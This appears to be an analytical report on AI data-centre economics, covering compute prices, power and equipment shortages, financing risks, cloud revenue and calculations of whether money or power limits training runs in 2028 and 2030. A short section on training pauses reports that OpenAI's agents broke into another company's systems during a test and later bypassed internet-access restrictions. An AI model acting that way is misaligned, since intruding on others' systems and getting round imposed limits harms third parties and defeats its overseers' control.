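On these figures, Anthropic was spending about half as much on compute as it earned. OpenAI's annualised revenue had passed $40 billion by August, but its planned spending on compute alone for 2026 was even higher. This comparison understates the gap, because annualised revenue is a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve, and a fast-growing company earns less than that over the whole year. OpenAI therefore depends more on investors than Anthropic does, and it has postponed its plan to sell shares to the public.

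The price of renting a GPU for an hour also rose about 30% between the start of the year and May, and Epoch thought demand from OpenAI and Anthropic was the most likely cause. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year, more than it spent on compute in all of 2025, for the whole of xAI's original Colossus cluster and part of Colossus 2. A developer with a fixed budget could rent almost a quarter less computing in May than in January, so the shortage had lowered the economic limit on the size of its training runs.

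### Shortages of power, equipment and permission

The grid cannot connect many of the planned data centres in time. By December 2025, large users had asked ERCOT, the grid operator for most of Texas, to connect 226 GW, about three times the capacity of all American data centres. Many requests probably won't lead to construction. PJM, which runs the grid in 13 states, warned in early 2026 that it could run short of capacity by 2027. It planned to make large users bring their own power or accept cuts when supply is tight.

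Developers who build their own power stations face a backlog of orders for gas turbines. Bousso (2026) reported in a Reuters column that delivery dates for large turbines stretch well into the late 2020s at Siemens Energy and GE Vernova, two of the main manufacturers. The consultancy Cleanview found 46 data centres that planned their own power stations, mostly gas-fired, with a combined capacity of 56 GW. Projects without turbines on order may wait as long as they would have waited for a grid connection. All of them also face a long wait for transformers.

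Memory chips have become more expensive too. A November social media post about AI companies' shares, described in Mint (2026), mentioned rising prices for GPUs, ordinary memory and the high-bandwidth memory used in AI chips. This is weak evidence on its own, but it fits the rise in rental prices.

Local opposition is harder for developers to overcome with money. Hindustan Times' *America's $10 trillion AI data centre boom faces delays, rising costs* (2026) cites Financial Times research that found more than 1,000 American communities tried to introduce temporary bans or other restrictions in 2026. RegLayer, a company that tracks regulation, counted at least 47 large projects that authorities had blocked or developers had delayed or withdrawn during the year. It called the count conservative because it covered only the largest projects. The count treats a three-month delay the same as a cancellation,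 so it is a poor guide to how much capacity the country will lose.

Most planned American data centre projects could fail without stopping the build-out. In October, analysts at the research firm Bernstein judged only about 35% of them to be credible. Cleanview's 56 GW was about 30% of planned capacity in February, which implies a total of nearly 190 GW. If 35% of that went ahead, the country would gain about 65 GW, more than the 50 GW of AI capacity that Epoch and EPRI thought plausible by 2030. The comparison is rough, because some of the new capacity would serve purposes other than AI, and Bernstein and Cleanview may have counted different projects.

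Near-term forecasts also show data centre construction speeding up despite shortages. In November S&P Global described power shortages, slow grid connections and local opposition, but projected that the United States and Canada would add about 20 GW of data centre capacity in 2027, compared with 8 GW in 2026. Even if a third of the 2027 capacity came a year late, about 13 GW would be added that year, still more than in 2026. Oracle alone delivered 850 MW from June to August, nearly three times as much as in the previous quarter.

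### How delays raise the cost of finance

A company that builds a data centre pays for much of it before earning any revenue. Nebius, which rents out AI chips, estimated that 5 GW would require about $250 billion of financing, or $50 billion per gigawatt. If the owner of a one-gigawatt site borrowed the full $50 billion at 8% interest, opening six months late would add $2 billion in interest. At 12%, it would add $3 billion. During the delay, the chips would also lose value and the owner would receive no rent.

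In November Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, warned that such delays could cause a severe shortage of cash across the industry in 2027. He argued that delays of only a few months between paying for computing power and earning revenue from it would require hundreds of billions of dollars. A simple calculation supports him:

extra capital tied up ≈ yearly spending × delay in years

If companies spend $1 trillion a year and their equipment starts earning three months late, they have to find another $250 billion. This estimate assumes that they pay the full price on the original date. The increase happens once, so if delays stayed at three months, the extra amount would grow only as fast as spending.

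A builder that falls behind schedule can also lose its customer. Anthropic may cancel a $45 billion agreement with Nscale, a British company that rents out AI chips, if Nscale misses its construction or financing deadlines. Nscale had only 25,000 advanced chips running in August and plans to have nearly 500,000. Cipher, a former cryptocurrency miner that is building a data centre in Texas for Anthropic's use, got more time by agreeing to pay the first $359 million of any cost overruns. The new terms required about $750 million more equity. Design changes by Anthropic and its partner Fluidstack partly caused the delay, but Cipher is paying much of the extra cost.

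Lenders have noticed these risks. During one week in October, shares in CoreWeave, one of the largest companies that rent out AI chips, lost almost a quarter of their value, and one of its bonds fell to a price that implied a serious risk of default. A $1.1 billion bond for a Virginia site that CoreWeave leases lost about 5% in the three weeks after its sale. When existing bonds are cheap, investors demand higher interest rates on new ones.

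More expensive finance then delays construction. By September, Nebius had raised only about a fifth of the $250 billion it needed. SB Energy, a developer majority-owned by the Japanese investor SoftBank, needs $174 billion to meet its commitments. It has not completed any data centres and has postponed selling shares to the public. If such companies start building late because they can't borrow, they are more likely to miss their customers' deadlines, and lenders become more cautious again.

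The largest companies are much less exposed to this cycle, because their lenders can rely on profits from the rest of the business. Late delivery even improved Microsoft's cash flow for a quarter. But Microsoft had been counting on capacity from outside suppliers, so financial trouble at a small supplier can still leave a large company with too few chips.

### Does revenue justify the spending?

Between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, revenue from renting out computing power rose 39% at Amazon's cloud business, 48% at Microsoft's and 103% at Google's. Their profits also grew, and Google Cloud's operating income more than tripled. Amazon expects its cloud revenue to grow more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. Customers have signed contracts for a further $677 billion of services with Microsoft (*FY27 Q1*), $664 billion with Oracle and $561 billion with Google Cloud. Rental prices have also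 risen, which would be surprising if companies had built too much.

The cloud businesses of Amazon, Microsoft and Google together earned about $110 billion in the quarter, $39 billion more than a year before. Over a full year, that increase is worth $157 billion. The three companies planned to spend nearly $600 billion on capex in 2026. By a rough calculation, if the assets last five years, they cost $120 billion a year, which the added revenue covers with some left for electricity and staff. If they last three years, close to the lifespan Cottier and colleagues assumed for chips, they cost $200 billion a year, which is more than the added revenue.

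The calculation mixes several things that the companies do not report separately. Buildings last longer than chips, some of the capex pays for robots and satellites or for Google's own services, and some of the cloud revenue is unrelated to AI. Data centres that open in late 2026 will earn most of their revenue in later years. Still, the calculation suggests that the spending of 2026 could pay for itself if chips remain useful for around five years and demand holds up, though it doesn't show that capex could grow by another 70% in 2027 and still pay for itself.

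Sceptics can also point out that much of the contracted revenue depends on a few customers. SB Energy's contracts could bring in $430 billion, largely from OpenAI, which can't cover its present compute bill from revenue. OpenAI is also one of Oracle's main customers. If investors stopped funding OpenAI, SB Energy and Oracle would lose part of the revenue meant to repay their debts. Suppliers are also financing some of the demand for their own products. Nvidia has invested in Nscale, Nebius and SB Energy, and Amazon has invested in Anthropic, one of its largest cloud customers.

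Meta has no large cloud business, so it has to recover most of its spending through advertising. Its revenue grew 26% over the year, but its costs grew 36%, excluding a large legal charge. Alphabet's advertising business, which has paid for most of the company's investment, grew only 11%.

Investors have become less patient with companies that use more cash than they generate. Alphabet's shares fell about 10% after its third-quarter results, although its cloud revenue had doubled. Amazon's fell 7% despite its fastest cloud growth in nearly five years (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). Microsoft's shares rose. Falling share prices make it more expensive for Alphabet and Amazon to raise money by issuing new shares, but don't prevent either company from building.

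### Training pauses for safety

OpenAI also held back training in 2026 for safety reasons, rather than because of cost or supply. After its agents broke into another company's systems during a test in July, it paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. In late September it paused training of its most capable models again, after agents bypassed restrictions on internet access. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. The August pauses lasted weeks, much less than typical construction delays.

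## Both limits calculated for training runs in 2028 and 2030

The largest training run possible in 2028 or 2030 depends mainly on how much a developer can spend and how much power it can get. Pauses of a few weeks make little difference. The calculations below are original and use published figures only as inputs. They show the size of the run that each of three up-front cluster budgets ($50 billion, $150 billion and $500 billion) would buy, and the power that run would need.

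### What each budget buys

In 2024 a large cluster cost about $45,000 and drew about 1.7 kilowatts for each H100. The price comes from *Slowdown After 2028*, which put a complete system of 100,000 H100s at $4 billion to $5 billion. Suppose that from 2024 a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing speed each year, and a watt supports 1.28 times as much. Over six years these rates compound to factors of 7.5 and 4.4, so in 2030 one H100-equivalent costs and draws:

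$45,000 ÷ 7.53 ≈ $6,000

1,700 watts ÷ 4.40 ≈ 387 watts

Four years of improvement give $11,700 and 633 watts for 2028. In a nine-month run (23.7 million seconds) at 16-bit precision and 40% utilisation, each H100-equivalent does:

1e15 × 0.40 × 23.7 million ≈ 9.5e21 FLOP

Dividing a budget by the cost of one H100-equivalent gives the size of the cluster, and the power and training compute follow from that.

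| Year | Budget | H100-equivalents | Power | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | $50 billion | 4.3 million | 2.7 GW | 4e28 FLOP |
| 2028 | $150 billion | 12.8 million | 8.1 GW | 1.2e29 FLOP |
| 2028 | $500 billion | 43 million | 27 GW | 4e29 FLOP |
| 2030 | $50 billion | 8.4 million | 3.2 GW | 8e28 FLOP |
| 2030 | $150 billion | 25 million | 9.7 GW | 2.4e29 FLOP |
| 2030 | $500 billion | 84 million | 32 GW | 8e29 FLOP |

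A given budget buys twice as much compute in 2030 as in 2028. The larger training run needs a fifth more power, because on these assumptions chips get cheaper faster than they get more efficient.

### The budget at which power runs out

Epoch's 2024 study estimated that one training run could draw about 8 GW in 2030, spread over several sites. It gave no figure for 2028, but on the same growth path, American AI data centres would have about 15 GW that year. A run with the same 26% share as in 2030 would get about 4 GW. The largest site planned for mid-2028 would have 2.3 GW for its computing hardware, so a 4 GW run would probably need a second site.

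Eight gigawatts would supply 20.7 million H100-equivalents in 2030. They could do 2e29 FLOP in nine months and would cost about $124 billion. Four gigawatts in 2028 would support 6e28 FLOP and cost about $74 billion. A developer with a smaller budget would run out of money first, and one with a larger budget would run out of power. This crossover budget has a simple formula:

crossover budget = power available × cost per gigawatt

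The length of the run, the number format and utilisation don't affect which limit a developer reaches first. They change how many FLOP a chip performs, but not what the chip costs or how much power it draws. For example, a developer who trains for longer gets a larger run from the same cluster.

The formula also shows a problem with these results, because a cluster that costs $124 billion and draws 8 GW works out to less than $16 billion per gigawatt, about half of what companies pay today.

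### What a gigawatt costs

Published costs differ partly because some are per gigawatt of IT power, which runs the computing hardware, and others are per gigawatt of total power, which includes cooling and other overheads. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data centre database, as of November 2026, gives $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, made up of $26 billion for servers and networks and $12 billion for buildings, land and utility works. The cost is typically $30 billion per gigawatt of total power. The 1.7 kilowatts per H100 also included cooling, so $30 billion is the figure to compare with $16 billion.

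A year earlier, Epoch AI had used $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. Most of the apparent drop in price comes from the change of unit from server power to IT power. IT power includes other equipment in the cluster and is about 1.14 times server power, so the earlier figure equals about $39 billion per gigawatt of IT power.

Other estimates are mostly higher. Bernstein put a gigawatt at about $35 billion, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025), while Nvidia's figure was $50 billion to $60 billion. Bernstein thought Nvidia's figure was probably based on later generations of chips. Young Liu, chairman of the server manufacturer Foxconn, has since said that a gigawatt of Vera Rubin, Nvidia's successor to Blackwell, will cost up to $47 billion. Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* estimates that a gigawatt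 would hold up to 3,557 racks at about $9.1 million each, or $32 billion for the racks alone.

*Musings on Reported Cost of Compute (Oct 2025)* (2025), a forum essay, explains why press reports vary even more. The reported figure for the same gigawatt can be $10 billion for only the building and its power and cooling, $30 billion for the hardware, $45 billion for both, or $60 billion for a five-year rental contract. A $300 billion contract may therefore cover only about 5 GW, which the cloud company doesn't have to build all at once.

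### Why the first calculation is too cheap

The starting price accounts for a small part of the gap. At $45,000 for 1.7 kilowatts, the 2024 cluster cost $26 billion per gigawatt, compared with $30 billion today. The 2024 figure may be lower because it underestimates the cost of the data centre building. A breakdown in the discussion under *Slowdown After 2028* lists about $34,000 per chip for servers, $10,000 for the network and $5,000 for land, buildings, cooling and power. That $5,000 is equivalent to $3 billion per gigawatt, whereas Epoch AI put the cost of a data centre building at about $10 billion per gigawatt. With Epoch AI's figure, a 2024 cluster would already have cost more than $30 billion per gigawatt.

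Most of the gap comes from combining the two growth rates. If computing gets cheaper by a factor of 1.4 a year and more energy-efficient by only 1.28, the cost per watt falls by nearly 9% a year, or 42% by 2030. The factor of 1.4 is a trend for chips, but the calculation applied it to the whole cluster. Builders pay for transformers, cooling and floor space by the watt, and better chips reduce these costs only by needing less power for the same work.

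Epoch AI finds that even the chips' cost per watt has been almost flat. Manufacturers have charged more for each new generation. Adjusted for inflation, Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did at launch in 2016, though it is about 200 times as fast.

This is hard to reconcile with the newest estimate of price-performance. In August 2026 Epoch AI estimated that performance per dollar had grown 49% a year since 2023, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. In Epoch AI's earlier data, the energy efficiency of leading clusters grew 34% a year. If both rates held for the same chips, the price per watt would be falling by about 10% a year.

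The August estimate probably isn't a safe guide to 2030, because it covers only three years and most of the improvement came when buyers switched to Blackwell. Price-performance grew 6% a year until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled each year. The estimate also values Google's and Amazon's chips at what the companies pay their manufacturing partners, which is well below what an outside buyer would probably pay. A constant cost per watt is a more cautious assumption, and Foxconn's figure for the next generation suggests the cost could rise.

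### The calculation with today's cost

At a constant $30 billion per gigawatt, a given budget buys the same amount of power in both years: 1.7 GW for $50 billion, 5 GW for $150 billion and 16.7 GW for $500 billion. Only efficiency improves, so the cost of one H100-equivalent falls from about $19,000 in 2028 to about $11,600 in 2030. The crossover budget rises to $120 billion in 2028 and $240 billion in 2030.

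| Year | Budget | Run the budget could buy | Run the power allows | Largest feasible run | Binding constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | $50 billion | 2.5e28 FLOP | 6e28 FLOP | 2.5e28 FLOP | Money |
| 2028 | $150 billion | 7.5e28 FLOP | 6e28 FLOP | 6e28 FLOP | Power |
| 2028 | $500 billion | 2.5e29 FLOP | 6e28 FLOP | 6e28 FLOP | Power |
| 2030 | $50 billion | 4.1e28 FLOP | 2e29 FLOP | 4.1e28 FLOP | Money |
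| 2030 | $150 billion | 1.2e29 FLOP | 2e29 FLOP | 1.2e29 FLOP | Money |
| 2030 | $500 billion | 4.1e29 FLOP | 2e29 FLOP | 2e29 FLOP | Power |

Under the first set of costs, a developer spending $150 billion on a cluster in 2030 would not have had enough power to run it. At today's costs, the developer would spend the full $150 billion and leave 3 GW of the available power unused.

The lowest budget is in line with actual data center projects. At $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, Colossus 2 has already cost about $47 billion. Epoch AI expected Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to cost more than $100 billion when complete. The 2.3 GW of hardware planned there for mid-2028 would account for about $86 billion of that.

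Chips are unlikely to be the binding constraint at the crossover. The 4 GW cluster of 2028 would hold 6.3 million H100-equivalents, less than a third of what manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025. The 8 GW cluster of 2030 would hold about a fifth of the 100 million that Epoch estimated in 2024 one developer could get. Data could be a problem, since 2e29 FLOP is more than double Epoch's central estimate of the training compute that web text alone could support.

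The $240 billion crossover is very uncertain. Epoch's range for the power available to one run in 2030 was 2 to 45 GW, which puts the crossover between $60 billion and $1.35 trillion. The estimate also assumes that a developer can reach 8 GW by training across distant sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a 10 GW run that would use spare capacity at 23 gas power stations, with data centres near each one and 4,800 kilometres of fibre between them. It judges such a run technically feasible. If a developer had to use a single campus with 5 GW, the top of Epoch's range for one site, power would become the binding constraint at $150 billion.

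### How the result changes with the assumptions

The table changes one assumption at a time for 2030. The last column gives the largest feasible run for a developer with $150 billion, whichever constraint binds.

| Assumption | Crossover budget | Run at the crossover | Run with $150 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central case: 8 GW, nine months, 16-bit, $30 billion per gigawatt | $240 billion | 2e29 FLOP | 1.2e29 FLOP |
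| Training lasts 100 days | $240 billion | 7e28 FLOP | 4.5e28 FLOP |
| 8-bit precision | $240 billion | 4e29 FLOP | 2.4e29 FLOP |
| Efficiency grows 1.34 times a year | $240 billion | 2.6e29 FLOP | 1.6e29 FLOP |
| One run gets a third of the leading developer's power (3.3 GW) | $100 billion | 8e28 FLOP | 8e28 FLOP |
| American AI capacity reaches 50 GW, with 26% for one run (13 GW) | $390 billion | 3.2e29 FLOP | 1.2e29 FLOP |
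| Hardware price-performance grows 1.49 times a year from late 2026 | $170 billion | 2e29 FLOP | 1.7e29 FLOP |
| A gigawatt costs $47 billion | $380 billion | 2e29 FLOP | 8e28 FLOP |

The central case's estimate is probably too low because of the precision it assumes and too high because of the duration. Epoch AI believes most frontier runs already use 8-bit numbers, and nine months is longer than any frontier run that outsiders know of. A 100-day run at 8-bit precision would reach 1.4e29 FLOP on 8 GW, about 30% less than the central case.

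The developer's share of the available power has the largest effect on whether money or power limits the training run. If experiments and serving users used two-thirds of the leading company's AI power, a developer with $150 billion couldn't power its whole cluster. If American capacity reached 50 GW instead, the same developer would run out of money long before power.

The price-performance row applies the August trend to servers and networks but keeps buildings at about $9.5 billion per gigawatt. Even with this rapid improvement, a gigawatt would cost over $21 billion in 2030. Applying 1.49 to the whole $45,000 from 2024 would bring that below $11 billion, little more than the cost of the building alone.

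Cheaper chips or lower prices from Nvidia would lower the crossover budget, because a developer would reach the limit on power after spending less. *Musings on Reported Cost of Compute (Oct 2025)* puts the cost of servers for one gigawatt at about $20 billion. At a margin of roughly 70%, up to $14 billion of that would be profit. The essay estimates that a developer who avoided this margin might cut its total cost of compute, including electricity and upkeep, by up to 25%. If the up-front cost fell by 25%, the crossover budget would drop from $240 billion to $180 billion.

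### The revenue that would justify each budget

Epoch AI estimates that a data centre with 1 GW of IT power costs about $8.5 billion a year, or about 22% of its $38 billion up-front cost. The yearly cost includes the purchase price spread over the life of the equipment, with a return for investors, plus electricity, upkeep, staff and taxes. It would be about $13 billion (34% of the up-front cost) if the computing hardware lasted only three years, and $7 billion (18%) if it lasted seven.

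The last column below assumes that the training cluster is a third of the developer's total compute, so revenue has to cover three times as much hardware.

| Up-front budget | Yearly cost of the cluster | Yearly cost if hardware lasts three years | Revenue needed to cover all compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $11 billion | $17 billion | $34 billion |
| $150 billion | $34 billion | $51 billion | $100 billion |
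| $500 billion | $112 billion | $171 billion | $335 billion |

These are minimum figures, because they leave out staff pay and, for developers who rent their chips, the cloud company's profit. A five-year contract for 1 GW costs $11 billion to $13 billion a year, according to *Musings on Reported Cost of Compute (Oct 2025)*.

OpenAI's annualised revenue passed $40 billion in August 2026, which is enough for the $50 billion budget on this test. Anthropic was spending close to $40 billion a year on compute and infrastructure by late 2026, more than the yearly cost of a $150 billion cluster, though it needs most of its compute for other work. If OpenAI's revenue grew by half each year, it would reach $90 billion in 2028 and about $200 billion in 2030. That would be enough for the $150 billion budget by 2030, and very nearly by 2028, but not for the $500 billion budget. If revenue doubled each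 year, it would be enough for the $500 billion budget in 2030.

Investors can commit money before the revenue exists. In an August 2026 article listed on Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page, Campbell Hutcheson uses Anthropic's expansion to argue that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in frontier compute. That seems right for clusters costing $50 billion and perhaps $150 billion. A $500 billion cluster is much harder to imagine, because it would cost more than a year of all American investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking at the early 2026 rate of about $450 billion a year, or 1.4% of GDP.

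### The projection from supercomputer trends

Epoch AI's study of AI supercomputers, led by Konstantin Pilz, projected costs and power without modelling either limit. Pilz and colleagues fitted trends to 57 systems that opened between 2019 and early 2025 and ranked among the world's ten fastest at the time. The number of chips and the speed of each chip both grew by a factor of 1.6 a year, while hardware costs grew by a factor of 1.9 and power by 2.0. They extended these trends from Colossus, which then had 200,000 chips.

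For June 2030 this gave 2 million chips, together as fast as 20 million H100s, that would cost $200 billion and need 9 GW of power. That is $22 billion per gigawatt for hardware alone. Adding their estimate of $10 billion per gigawatt for the building brings the total to $290 billion, or $32 billion per gigawatt. Over nine months the system could do 1.9e29 FLOP. These figures are close to the crossover for 2030 at today's costs ($240 billion, 8 GW and 2e29 FLOP). The agreement supports the estimated cost per gigawatt, though both calculations rest on similar hardware trends.

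The projection for June 2028 was 3 million H100-equivalents, 2 GW and $50 billion of hardware, or about $70 billion including the building. Construction has moved faster. Colossus 2 passed the computing capacity and power projected for June 2027 at least seven months early, and Meta's Hyperion site is due to pass the computing capacity projected for June 2028 in January 2028.

Pilz and colleagues thought that developers could probably get the chips and the money for the 2030 system, but that power would be the main constraint. They estimated that 2 million chips would be 1% to 27% of the world's yearly production by then. They found that the largest company-owned supercomputers had consistently been about ten times as fast as the largest training runs required. If developers continue to use only about a tenth of their capacity for one run, the largest run of 2030 will be closer to 2e28 FLOP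 than 2e29.

### The 1e29 FLOP run in "AI in 2030"

*AI in 2030*, an Epoch AI report commissioned by Google DeepMind, bases its projection on the growth of training compute instead of supercomputers. If training compute keeps growing 4 to 5 times a year, training the largest models of 2030 will take about 1e29 FLOP, a thousand times as much as the largest models at the time of writing. Epoch AI expects this to require a $200 billion cluster and about 10 GW. At 2030 efficiency and 16-bit precision, a 10 GW cluster could do 1e29 FLOP in 112 days, so the projection doesn't depend on unusually long runs. If the $200 billion covers only hardware, as in the supercomputer study, buildings would bring the cost to around $300 billion.

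The report treated investment as a key uncertainty. It argued that revenue could justify the investment, since leading developers' revenue had roughly tripled each year and at that rate would exceed hundreds of billions of dollars before 2030. By the test above, a developer needs about $200 billion in yearly revenue for a $300 billion cluster that makes up a third of its compute. OpenAI would reach that revenue in early 2028 if its revenue kept tripling each year, but only in mid-2030 if it grew 50% a year.

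Two of the growth rates in Epoch AI's report are difficult to reconcile. It expects the world's installed AI computing power to grow 2.3 times a year, much more slowly than training runs. It explains that one frontier run used only about 2.5% of the installed total, which leaves room to grow. But even if runs grew only fourfold a year and stayed the same length, the largest would need 40% of the world's capacity after five years:

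2.5% × (4 ÷ 2.3)^5 ≈ 40%

At fivefold growth, a training run would need more than the entire installed capacity. Longer runs would reduce the share of capacity needed, but according to the report, runs are unlikely to get much longer. Either installed capacity has to grow faster than 2.3 times a year, as it did in 2025, or the growth of training runs has to slow before 2030.

### Nesov's argument for a slowdown

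Vladimir Nesov, in *Slowdown After 2028*, projected that the cost of training systems would become unaffordable soon after 2028. He compared three systems two years apart. GPT-4 trained on about 24,000 A100 chips in 2022, and the models of 2024 on about 100,000 H100s. OpenAI's Abilene site was to have 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips in 2026. Total speed rises about 160-fold over the four years, or 3.55 times a year. The cost rises from about $4.5 billion in 2024 to $25 billion in 2026, or 2.35 times a year. Continuing at this rate gives $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. (A slightly different version of his estimate gives $150 billion and $900 billion.)

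Nesov thought the 2028 system was borderline plausible, but that the 2030 one probably couldn't be built unless AI had become far more capable. Once spending stops growing, compute can grow only as fast as price-performance, which he estimated improves 1.4-fold a year. Compute would have grown about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, and the next 2,000-fold increase would take until around 2050.

His $770 billion system would need to earn about $170 billion a year to cover its costs. If it made up a third of its owner's compute, the owner would need revenue of around $500 billion a year, about twelve times OpenAI's annualised revenue in August 2026. To reach that, OpenAI's revenue would have to nearly double every year until 2030, which is slower than its recent growth but very fast for a business of that size.

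Limits on power will probably make the slowdown start earlier than Nesov's costs imply. His 2028 system would be as fast as 15 million H100s and draw about 9.5 GW at the efficiency expected for that year. That is more than twice the 4 GW estimated for one run, and three or four times the planned power of the largest site. At $30 billion per gigawatt, the system would also cost $285 billion instead of $140 billion. Nesov projected a run of only 5e28 FLOP because he assumed three and a half months of training. A developer with 4 GW could complete a run of that size in about seven and a half months.

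The later slowdown would also be sharper if the cost per watt stayed flat. A fixed budget would then buy the same number of gigawatts every year, and compute would grow only through efficiency gains, by a factor of about 1.28 a year. Another 2,000-fold increase would take 31 years instead of Nesov's 22.

One reader of the essay expected a milder slowdown because factories would keep expanding. The reader multiplied 1.3-fold yearly growth in chip production by 1.2-fold growth in chip performance to get combined growth of 1.56-fold a year. If spending stays flat, chip prices must fall as production grows, which Nvidia's high margins would allow. Nesov replied that removing those margins could cut the cost of a training system by at most 60%. A developer could make that saving only once, and it would bring the next 2,000-fold increase forward by less than three years.
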